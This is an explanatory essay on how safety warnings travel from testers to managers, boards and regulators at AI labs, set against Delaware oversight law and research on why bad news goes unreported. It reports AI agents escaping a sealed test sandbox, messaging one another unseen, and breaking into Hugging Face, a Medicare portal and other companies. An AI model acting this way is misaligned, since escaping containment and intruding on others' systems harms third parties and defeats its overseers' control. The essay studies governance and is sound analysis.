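# Information flow between safety teams, boards and outside regulators at AI labs

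## Who learns what at an AI lab

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Each has a safety team that tests models, monitors them as they run and investigates when something goes wrong. The safety team often sees a danger first but can seldom decide what to do about it. A decision body, which may be an internal panel, the board of directors or a board committee, has the authority to delay a release or stop a training run. Regulators, evaluators and companies that a model has harmed also need facts to make their own decisions. An information gap exists when one of these parties knows a fact that bears on a decision and the party making the decision does not.

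In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a closed test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners critical of OpenAI's restructuring, traces the incident to May, when an OpenAI team noticed agents messaging one another but did not understand what it meant. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. The critics could not establish whether the directors responsible for safety had heard about the earlier warning signs.

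### From the tester to the chief executive

In a hypothetical case, a tester is running a security evaluation on an unreleased model inside a sandbox, a set of computers sealed off from the internet. She sees in the logs that the model has reached another company's server and read a file there. At this point only she knows, and she decides whether to treat it as a finding. She may dismiss it as a logging error, in which case nobody above her will know there is anything to decide.

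Suppose she tells her manager, who has a schedule to keep and a dozen other anomalies to look at. The manager decides whether this is a bug to patch or an incident to report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, describes an internal response plan for incidents. Staff judge whether the event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify, then whether any law requires the company to report it. The framework mostly covers models that OpenAI has already released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The tester's model would arguably qualify, but someone would have to make that case.

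A finding can also go to an internal review panel. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose role is defined in the *Preparedness Framework*, a voluntary policy of April 2025. Staff compile a model's test results into a Capabilities Report, and SAG determines whether the model has crossed a danger threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A Safeguards Report then sets out the planned protections and the remaining risk. The people who compile these reports have a good deal of control over what the panel sees. SAG can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or recommend stricter conditions, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, so the panel cannot stop a deployment by itself.

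Under the same policy, a tester can bypass her manager, because any employee may raise a concern about a possible violation. Any employee may also ask for a summary of test results and of SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive material.

It is uncertain how much of this still describes daily practice. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Financial Times reported the same month that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). OpenAI's newest account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. It adds that these determinations "may be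 reviewed" with SAG, but that wording leaves open which ones are.

The chief executive, at the top of this chain, hears what managers and the panel pass up and weighs it against the launch date, competitors and legal exposure. In most companies the chief executive also has a large say in what the board discusses, and so largely decides whether and when the directors hear of the tester's finding.

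### The board committee and the 2025 agreements

OpenAI has two boards, one for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. The foundation controls the PBC, which is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The current structure dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in return for commitments. KPBS (2025) reported that the foundation kept a stake of about 26 percent, worth $130 billion at the time. The foundation also holds special shares that give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them.

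Not For Private Gain goes through the commitments one by one, and several bear directly on the tester's finding:

- On safety and security matters the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh the financial interests of stockholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, oversees safety practice across the whole organisation and has a contractual right of approval over the PBC's actions in that area. It can require protective measures, up to halting a release.
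- The SSC's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, with the right to observe PBC meetings.
- The PBC must supply the nonprofit with the staff and resources it reasonably needs, at no cost.
- Leaders of both bodies must meet the attorneys general's staff regularly.

The SSC has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and that its requests for more data had held up others. When and why the committee intervened is not public.

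It is weaker evidence about incidents, because a stray connection in a test sandbox has no date or file that brings it up for final review, as a release does. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 names the SSC as a body that staff will consult on material changes to the framework, but sets no point at which an incident must go to the committee. The internal response plan may set one. If it doesn't, the SSC learns of an incident when an executive reports it or a director happens to ask about it. Directors of a Delaware company have a legal duty to try to set up a system for reporting such incidents to them. The critics want OpenAI to publish how the SSC learned of past incidents.

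The committee's independence is limited but growing. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they oversee a company they are also responsible for. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state secured a requirement that, within a year, at least two nonprofit directors, including the SSC's chair, stay off the PBC's board. For ten months Kolter was the only such director. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who led OpenAI's alignment work until 2021, to its board and to the SSC. He is only a non-voting observer at the PBC, so he appears to be the second director the state required.

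Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has dedicated staff for overseeing the PBC. If it has none, a few part-time directors depend on the company for nearly everything they know about it. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. That standard is sensible and would serve the committee just as well.

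### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation with a board, but a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses some of the directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees had no financial stake in the company and that the share of directors they choose would grow in steps to a majority. Under that design, the Trust can change who sits on the board but has no general power to approve or block a model. The tester's finding would matter to the trustees mainly as evidence of how well the directors were doing their job.

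Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company. In 2025, Google DeepMind described two internal bodies: a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles, and an AGI Safety Council under its co-founder Shane Legg, which recommends safety measures for more powerful systems. Both consist of insiders, so they resemble SAG more than the SSC, and a finding would still have to go through Google's executives to reach Alphabet's directors. These descriptions of Anthropic and Google DeepMind predate the incidents of 2026, and either company may have changed its arrangements since.

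### Who hears outside the company, and what they can do

Executives and lawyers usually decide whether a regulator hears of the tester's finding. What happens next depends a great deal on which outsider is involved.

A state attorney general can demand documents and sue, and California's, Rob Bonta, has done both. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, served a subpoena later that month and sued OpenAI on November 16, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent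 one and notified the organisations affected. The suit names both the nonprofit foundation and the PBC as defendants, so the foundation may have to answer in court for events that its directors did not hear of at the time.

In California, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services under SB 53, its law on frontier AI. The European equivalent is the EU AI Office, which supervises the largest general-purpose models under the EU AI Act and can investigate a developer. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU AI Office. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, and notes that it remains unclear whether the Act required OpenAI to report the attack.

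The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, and the UK's AI Security Institute test models, largely by agreement with the developers, and advise their governments. Neither is a licensing authority, so a warning from either works by persuading the lab or by reaching a part of government that can give orders. Christiano holds a post at CAISI as well as his seat on the SSC. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government role he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The recusal guards against a conflict of interest, but it also means that he should not serve as a channel between CAISI and the SSC.

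Independent evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, learn only what their contracts allow. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for work inside its labs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Evaluators can publish within limits, while regulators often cannot publish in the middle of a case. Apollo's terms, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

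The company whose server the model entered can change its passwords, warn its customers, call the police and go public, and every hour of delay harms it. It may also learn of the intrusion before the lab does. Hugging Face did, and its announcement prompted OpenAI to start looking. OpenAI lists word from regulators or the press among the ways to detect an incident, so information that should pass from the tester outward sometimes reaches the lab from outside.

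Journalists have no power to compel disclosure, but they can publish, and even a request for comment can pressure a lab into disclosing. Fischer and Presta write that when Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it.

### Authorised briefings, protected disclosures and leaks

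The same log file can leave the building in three ways, with very different results for the person who sends it.

An authorised briefing is a company-approved disclosure to an outsider. OpenAI gave one when it let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. An executive or a lawyer can authorise a briefing without the board's approval, so an evaluator can know more than the directors even if nobody has broken a rule.

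A protected disclosure is a report that a worker makes to a recipient named in law, and for which the employer may not punish the worker. For example, a tester makes a protected disclosure if she sends her logs to a state attorney general under a whistleblower statute that names that office, and she meets the statute's conditions.

A leak is disclosure that the company has not approved and the law does not protect. Sending a lab's logs to a reporter would normally count. Leaks can be hard to identify from outside. On July 24, 2026, Reuters, citing sources, reported that OpenAI had failed for a week to notice what its agents had done. That was probably a leak, but a reader cannot tell whether someone at the company had approved the conversation.

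### Four kinds of gap

Sometimes nobody recognises that a fact is worth reporting. The plainest example is the agents' message board at OpenAI. Not For Private Gain relates that heavy agent activity crashed the service the agents were using, and that OpenAI wiped the board as a side effect of rebuilding the service. A stricter rule about escalation, meaning passing a concern up to someone who can act on it, would have done little good, because the staff who saw the messages did not recognise them as a concern.

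In other cases somebody understands the fact and withholds it. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI did this by refusing to give detailed information about the full set of incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has been transparent. Outsiders will find the dispute hard to settle, because deliberate withholding looks much like a slow legal review until a court orders the documents released.

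Information can also arrive late. After one of its agents breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its own investigation. Wanting to get the facts straight first is a respectable motive, but it delayed the disclosure.

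The last kind of gap is the hardest for senior people to notice, because they do receive a report. The tester writes that the model broke into another company's server. Her manager reports unexpected network activity. The panel's summary describes a sandbox misconfiguration, now patched, and the board papers mention improvements to test infrastructure. None of these statements is false, but only the first mentions the break-in. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI on June 27, two weeks before the attack. Responders linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", so anyone who received that advice got the warning and the reassurance together.

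## What a board has a duty to know

Directors of a Delaware company must try, in good faith, to set up a system that brings important facts to them, and must respond when it brings them a warning. Lawyers call this the oversight duty, or the Caremark duty, after the 1996 case that established it. It doesn't require directors to know everything their staff know. OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so their directors have this duty.

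Stockholders usually enforce the duty through a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company, so outsiders harmed by the product get nothing from the suit. Because directors normally decide whether a company sues, stockholders must first show that asking the board to act would be futile. When judges decide that question, early in the case, they assume the complaint is accurate. As a result, the best-known rulings rest mostly on allegations that were never tested at trial.

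### Two ways to breach the duty

Caremark International was a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to send it patients, and it eventually paid out about $250 million. Its stockholders argued that the directors should have known what the branches were doing.

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. William Allen, the judge in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), read that precedent narrowly. He wrote that directors could trust employees who seemed honest, but also had to try in good faith to make sure the company had a reporting system reasonably designed to give senior managers and the board timely and accurate information. He left the system's level of detail to the directors' business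 judgment and accepted that no system would catch every violation.

Allen then concluded that the Caremark directors had very probably done nothing wrong. Their outside auditor had found no material weaknesses in the company's controls, lawyers had advised that the contracts with doctors were legal, and employees had a confidential hotline for reporting illegal conduct. He approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing and the company set up a compliance committee to meet at least four times a year. He also called the stockholders' theory "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment.

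The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after failing to report suspicious transactions. Directors breach the duty if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one but consciously ignore the warnings (red flags) it produces. The bank's directors won because they had a reporting system, even though it had failed.

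Both kinds of breach require bad faith, and most claims fail for lack of it. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) explains that directors must have known they were not doing their jobs or have ignored red flags in front of them, so carelessness is not enough. Although that bar is high, *Stone* made oversight part of the duty of loyalty. This matters because a company's charter can shield directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

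### What Blue Bell's directors never heard

Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream. In early 2015 its plants had an outbreak of the bacterium listeria, and three people died. The company recalled every product and laid off over a third of its workforce. A stockholder obtained the board's minutes and sued. The Delaware Supreme Court's ruling in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) compared what the managers allegedly knew with what those minutes contained.

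| Date | What managers knew | What the board's minutes contain |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Five positive listeria tests in 2013, then two positive laboratory reports from the Oklahoma plant within a week | Nothing about listeria |
| April 2014 | More positive listeria tests, and three results for coliform bacteria far above legal limits | Plant operations "discussed briefly", and a good report from the Texas environmental regulator |
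| September 2014 | Repeated positive tests, which reached ten for the year | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| February 19, 2015 | Notice from Texas health officials, six days earlier, of listeria in Blue Bell samples | No discussion of listeria |
| February 25, 2015 | A limited recall under way for two days | The first mention: the federal regulator was working with Texas inspectors on the recall |

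Starting in 2009, before the listeria tests, inspectors had found condensation dripping into cartons, open containers of ingredients and, in one plant, a spider and its web near the ingredients. They had reported some of this directly to the chief executive. Even after the first recall, the directors held no emergency meetings to follow events. A month later they passed a resolution expressing support for management.

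The lower court had dismissed the case. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, paid for outside audits and followed the federal rules on monitoring, and its managers reported regularly to the board on operations. The lower court concluded from this that a system existed and that the stockholder was really complaining about how well it worked.

Strine and his colleagues reversed the decision because those measures belonged to management and brought no food safety information to the directors. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for food safety, no regular time to discuss it at meetings and no rule requiring managers to send it important safety reports. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) highlights the court's "bottom-line requirement" that the board must try.

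The court called food safety "essential and mission critical" because Blue Bell had a single product and could survive only if customers believed that product was safe to eat. A board might reasonably leave many subjects to managers, but it could not leave this one to them without asking for any reports.

The directors did hear about safety once in 2014, when they learned of the successful audit. When managers choose what to report, a favourable audit is likely to reach the board sooner than a bad swab result. A rule that managers must report certain results to the board removes that choice.

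### The officers' duty to report upward

Blue Bell's managers knew about the listeria but, according to the stockholder, didn't tell the board. Until 2023, Delaware courts had expressly recognised an oversight duty only for directors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non-Director Corporate Officers*. Laster (2023) then held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that officers, the senior executives who run a company day to day, also owe this duty.

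Stockholders had sued David Fairhurst, the global head of human resources at McDonald's, alleging that he had ignored widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. Workers had given warning by filing coordinated complaints with the federal employment regulator and walking out in thirty cities. Laster reasoned that directors can receive only the information that officers gather and pass on. An officer must therefore try in good faith to set up an information system for his area, and must address red flags or report them upward. He defined a red flag broadly, as information that matters to the officer's duties or that a more senior officer or the board would want to have.

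Officers are usually responsible only for their own areas, but an officer who receives credible information that the company is breaking the law cannot dismiss it as another department's problem. Liability still requires bad faith. Directors may rely on an officer they have no reason to doubt, so a board can be blameless for a failure that is its executive's fault.

At an AI lab, this duty would probably not apply to the tester who finds that a model has entered another company's server, because she is unlikely to be an officer. It could apply to the head of safety, if that person ranks as an officer, and it would certainly apply to the chief executive. On Laster's reasoning, either of them would breach the duty by deliberately withholding the incident from the board, even if the directors had a good reporting system.

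This duty can be hard to enforce. On March 1, 2023, five weeks after Laster's ruling, the court dismissed the claims against both the board and the former officers, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023). Duane Morris' *Demand Futility Saves McDonald’s Former Executive* (2023) explains that the claim against Fairhurst failed because the stockholders could not show that asking the board to sue him would have been futile. If the directors did nothing wrong themselves, they decide whether to sue an officer who withheld information from them.

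### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a new program that could push the plane's nose down relied on a single faulty sensor. Casebriefs' *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes that investigators found that the program had not been explained well enough to pilots and regulators.

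The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew that Boeing's MCAS program existed, but the FAA unit that set pilot training requirements did not know that Boeing had extended it to flight at low speeds. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that unit, which then left MCAS out of its training report. Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million criminal penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.

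On the facts alleged in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety before the first crash, and no rule required managers to report on it. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the directors about the Lion Air crash roughly a week later and told them the fleet was safe. In mid-November *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about the new program. Muilenburg disputed the story. The directors held an optional conference call later that month, and in February they decided to delay any investigation of their own until regulators finished theirs. The second plane crashed in March, and in April the board set up a committee to review how Boeing designed its airplanes.

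The directors had an alarming account of the first crash from a newspaper and a reassuring one from their chief executive, and they acted on the reassuring one.

The judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed both kinds of oversight claim to go ahead. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), the first claim was that the directors had failed to set up safety oversight before the Lion Air crash, and the second was that they had ignored red flags between that crash and the next. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021) notes that those red flags included media reports, so directors cannot safely ignore a warning just because it came from a journalist instead of their own staff. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company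 Derivative Litigation* notes, but she ruled before Laster extended the duty to officers.

Missing documents also hurt the directors' case. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) quotes Zurn's view that a court could infer that helpful information did not exist if it was absent from the documents Boeing had produced. In their *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors objected that she had only a partial record. The parties settled before a trial could complete it. The settlement included a $237.5 million payment to Boeing and reforms that included an independent board committee on aerospace safety and at least three directors with relevant expertise.

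In January 2024, after those reforms, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Stockholders sued again, and this time Zurn (2026) dismissed the case in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The board now discussed safety at every meeting. Its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and staff aimed to report significant safety incidents to the committee or the board within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. The directors had read about defective parts from a supplier, debris left inside aircraft, lost tools and repairs done out of sequence.

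None of this had prevented the accident, and Zurn observed that much of the reporting was unrelated to its causes, but she found no bad faith. Delaware courts do not assume that every "corporate trauma" results from an error by the board, as Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) explains.

### Is model safety mission critical for an AI lab?

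The case for treating an AI lab like Blue Bell or Boeing runs as follows:

1. Directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks that are central to their company's business.
2. Model safety is central to an AI lab, because models are what it sells and a dangerous one can bring investigations, lawsuits and the loss of customers.
3. The lab has legal obligations in this area, such as the duty to report critical safety incidents under California's SB 53.
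4. Testing and compliance work by management does not satisfy the board's own duty, as Blue Bell's directors discovered.
5. The directors therefore need their own source of safety information, which in practice means a committee or regular time at meetings, plus a rule about which incidents staff must report to them.
6. Directors who receive a serious warning through that channel and knowingly do nothing are acting in bad faith.

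The argument depends mostly on the second premise. It fits OpenAI and Anthropic well, since they sell little besides access to their models. It is harder to apply to Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, although Boeing also has several lines of business and that did not protect its directors in 2021. A sceptic could add that customers may keep using a model that once escaped from a sandbox, whereas they would not buy ice cream contaminated with listeria. But it is hard to call such a failure peripheral when the Hugging Face attack has already brought OpenAI a European investigation and a lawsuit from California's attorney general.

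The third premise is weaker than it was for Blue Bell. Food and aviation companies have worked under detailed safety rules for decades, while the laws on frontier AI are new and mostly concern disclosure. Oversight claims are easiest to make when a company has broken the law. But in the 2026 Boeing case, Zurn looked for notice of "ongoing violations of law or a risk of serious corporate trauma", and the second half of that phrase could cover a dangerous model that breaks no specific rule. No Delaware court appears to have decided whether it does for an AI lab.

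Even if all six premises hold, hindsight is a problem, because anyone who knows about the July attack will find it hard to believe that OpenAI's staff did not understand the agents' messages in May. Delaware's judges share this concern, and Allen warned about second-guessing by "ill-equipped judges or juries". Hindsight is a good reason to doubt a claim that directors ignored a red flag, but it does little to rebut a claim that they had no reporting system, because minutes written before the accident can show whether one existed, as they did at Blue Bell.

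AI also lacks a settled safety standard. Blue Bell's managers could compare a coliform result with a legal limit, but there is no agreed number of times a model may try to leave its sandbox before the board should hear about it. The labs have partly filled this gap with their own danger thresholds, and directors can ask for results measured against them, although a company can rewrite its own thresholds. Still, the board's duty does not depend on agreement about how safe is safe enough. A director can insist on being told whenever a model enters somebody else's computer.

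The most serious objection is that the legal standard is low enough to meet with formal procedures alone. A lab could copy Boeing's reforms, with a committee, a standing agenda item and a 24-hour reporting rule, and be fairly safe in court even if the reports didn't cover the right dangers. OpenAI already has the SSC, which has delayed releases, so a claim that it has no system at all would probably fail. Stockholders would then have to show that particular directors knew of a particular warning and consciously did nothing, and there is little public evidence about what OpenAI's directors knew.

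The rules can make vague reports attractive. Directors whose board papers state that a model broke into another company have notice and must respond, but if the papers describe only improvements to test infrastructure, the directors can later say truthfully that nobody warned them. Law firms advise boards to keep good records. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021), for example, stresses documents that the company can give to stockholders who demand them. Good records help a careful board prove that it was careful, but they also give everyone who drafts board papers a reason to think about how a judge will read them.

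Delaware's oversight duty can punish a board that makes no effort, but it does less to ensure that a board making some effort gets the right facts. The duty is still useful at an AI lab, because a committee with a right to safety reports is in a much better position than one without. But a lab should aim to do more than satisfy Delaware law.

### Public benefit corporations and nonprofits

Directors of a public benefit corporation owe the same oversight duty, but they have more reasons to want information. Delaware's statute requires them to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the public benefit named in the charter, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Suppose a model enters someone else's server and nobody outside the lab finds out. The directors of an ordinary company might decide that the intrusion cost the company nothing and did not need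 their attention. At a public benefit corporation, the server owner's interests count in their own right, so the directors have a reason to hear about the intrusion even if it will never lead to a lawsuit.

OpenAI's company directors are allowed to consider only the mission on safety and security matters, so they would struggle to defend a minimal reporting system by arguing that a better one would have slowed product launches.

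The wider duty is difficult to enforce. Members of the public cannot sue under the statute, and stockholders who want to challenge how directors balanced competing interests generally need at least 2 percent of the shares. The OpenAI Foundation holds far more than that, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to approve a lawsuit against themselves.

The foundation's own board is in a different position, because a nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors owe their duties to the charitable mission, and state attorneys general enforce those duties. The second premise needs no argument about revenue here, because the safety of OpenAI's models is central to that mission. An attorney general also doesn't have to show that asking the board to sue would have been futile, which the McDonald's stockholders failed to show.

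The foundation's directors can still defend themselves by showing that they acted in good faith, and the SSC is good evidence that they have tried to set up a system. How well that system works depends on what the company sends to the committee and when. If California's subpoena covers the SSC's minutes, Bonta's lawyers can compare them with the engineers' records month by month, as the Blue Bell stockholder compared board minutes with listeria tests.

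## Why warnings stop before they reach the board

Blue Bell's managers had positive listeria tests for more than a year before the board's minutes mentioned listeria. A court wants to know whether anyone acted in bad faith, but researchers who study organisations are more interested in why ordinary, mostly honest people fail to pass on a warning. Their explanations concern the person who has the bad news, the reports that carry it, or the board itself.

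### Reluctance to pass on bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the MUM effect, short for "mum about undesirable messages". Earlier work had not settled whether people dislike passing on bad news itself or are protecting their own image. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed their experiment to rule out other influences, such as a history between the messenger and the recipient or an obvious punishment for the messenger. Participants learned that a stranger should phone home for either good or bad news, and then had a chance to tell him. They passed on the good news more fully than the bad.

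People can be reluctant to pass on bad news even to a stranger, when they have no angry boss to fear. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. In every city except Madrid, people who found the cards returned more of those with good news than those with bad news, but only when the message was important.

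In a later experiment with 309 people, reported in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, participants were more reluctant to give bad news whether they did so face to face, by text or by email. Their reluctance seemed to come more from private discomfort at upsetting the recipient than from concern for their own image. If that holds at work, a new reporting form will not by itself make people willing to report bad news.

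These experiments deliberately removed most office pressures. A manager at an AI lab who reports that a model has broken into another company may delay a launch and annoy the person who sets her pay, so the experiments could understate the problem. They could also overstate it, because a manager who thinks people could be hurt has a strong reason to overcome her discomfort, and the participants had little.

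### Organisational silence

Reluctance can also spread through a workforce. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that forces within many organisations cause employees in general to withhold information about problems. Employees see what happens to colleagues who speak up, discuss it with each other and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. A new tester can pick up that belief without having had a warning of her own rejected.

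The evidence for the theory in the 2000 article comes mostly from surveys and interviews. In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. They also report that 85 percent of the working MBA students they interviewed had at some point felt unable to raise a concern. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* gives the same percentage for a 2003 study of 40 full-time employees, and the two figures may well come from the same interviews.

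The interview study is too small to show how common silence is across the economy, and its participants were often silent about matters such as workflow that would never concern a board. It is more useful for understanding why employees stay silent. The third most common reason was the belief that speaking up would make no difference, according to NYU Stern's *Research in the News*. A promise not to punish employees who speak up would not change that belief, because they would still need to see a warning change a decision.

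### Optimistic status reports

Often the employee does speak up, but the report becomes more optimistic as it moves up the hierarchy. Software projects are a good place to study this, because managers must regularly report whether a project is on schedule, and it eventually becomes clear whether those reports were accurate. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, surveyed project managers about how often and how strongly they biased their reports. They found that about 60 percent of reports were biased, and that the bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management* lists this finding alongside the "ninety percent" syndrome, in which managers exaggerate how much of a project they have completed.

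The figure is based on what project managers were willing to admit, so it could be too low. It also counts shading of any size, so it includes minor cases, such as a manager reporting a two-week delay as one week.

Other surveys looked at when people misreport. *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 professionals working on government systems, found more bias on projects that were large, important and weakly controlled. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a separate survey of about 250 people on state government projects. It found that people who were more ambitious about their careers or more willing to take risks were more likely to misreport. Frontier model development is large and important, and it attracts ambitious people. None of these surveys covered AI labs, but they give a board little reason to assume that its own reports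 are accurate.

### Why a stricter board may hear less

The chief executive can also have a rational motive for withholding information from the board. A board both advises and monitors the chief executive, and it needs the same facts for both jobs. Adams and Ferreira's *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) models the resulting trade-off mathematically. A chief executive who shares what he knows gets better advice but is also monitored more closely. Independent directors monitor more strictly, so he has more to lose by informing them.

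Suppose a chief executive gains 10 units from a board's advice, but loses freedom worth 6 units to him if he informs a friendly board and 14 if he informs a strict, independent one. He will inform only the friendly board. Stockholders may then do better with friendly directors than with independent ones, who would know very little.

The result assumes that the chief executive knows things the board doesn't, can choose whether to share them, and wants the board's advice. The last assumption fits a merger better than a safety incident. A chief executive whose model has escaped from its sandbox needs engineers, and he may have no use for the directors' views on network security. In that case even a friendly board would hear nothing, and making directors friendlier would only weaken their monitoring.

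The model's assumption that sharing is voluntary fails when a board can demand facts before approving a decision. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can do this before a release, but a sandbox escape doesn't need its approval, so the assumption is closer to the truth for incidents.

Later theory narrowed the case for friendly boards. Baldenius, Meng and Qiu (2016), in *Biased Boards*, found that a board somewhat aligned with the chief executive is best when he has a large information advantage and the directors cannot commit in advance to how they will respond. A board that can make such commitments does better if it is biased against him. A safety committee could, for instance, commit to treating promptly reported incidents as problems to fix and concealed ones as grounds for dismissal. It would then rely less on friendliness to learn about incidents.

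Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, add that chief executives can now get private advice from AI systems, so they rely less on the board's advice and have less reason to share information with it. In the paper's model, firms respond by making boards less independent, and chief executives become harder to remove.

Direct evidence is hard to get because researchers cannot easily observe what a chief executive chose not to tell the board. In surveys, directors who see themselves mainly as monitors say they take less part in boardroom discussion than directors whose chief executive often asks for their advice. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that strictness caused the silence, since directors who hear little may conclude that monitoring is the only job left to them. The model is a good reason for a strict board to want sources other than the chief executive,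 but not to become less strict.

### Four handovers and a direct line

Even if everyone usually passes warnings on, a long chain will lose many of them. Suppose a tester's warning has to go from her to her manager, then to a review panel, the chief executive and finally the board. That makes four handovers. If the warning survives each one with probability 0.8, its chance of reaching the board is

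0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41, or 41 percent.

A lab could add a separate line with a single handover, such as an internal auditor who reports straight to a board committee. This line would fail 20 percent of the time, while the chain fails 59 percent of the time. If the two fail independently, both fail about 12 percent of the time (0.20 × 0.59), so the warning arrives by at least one route 88 percent of the time. Most of the improvement comes from the new line being short, since it alone would deliver 80 percent of warnings.

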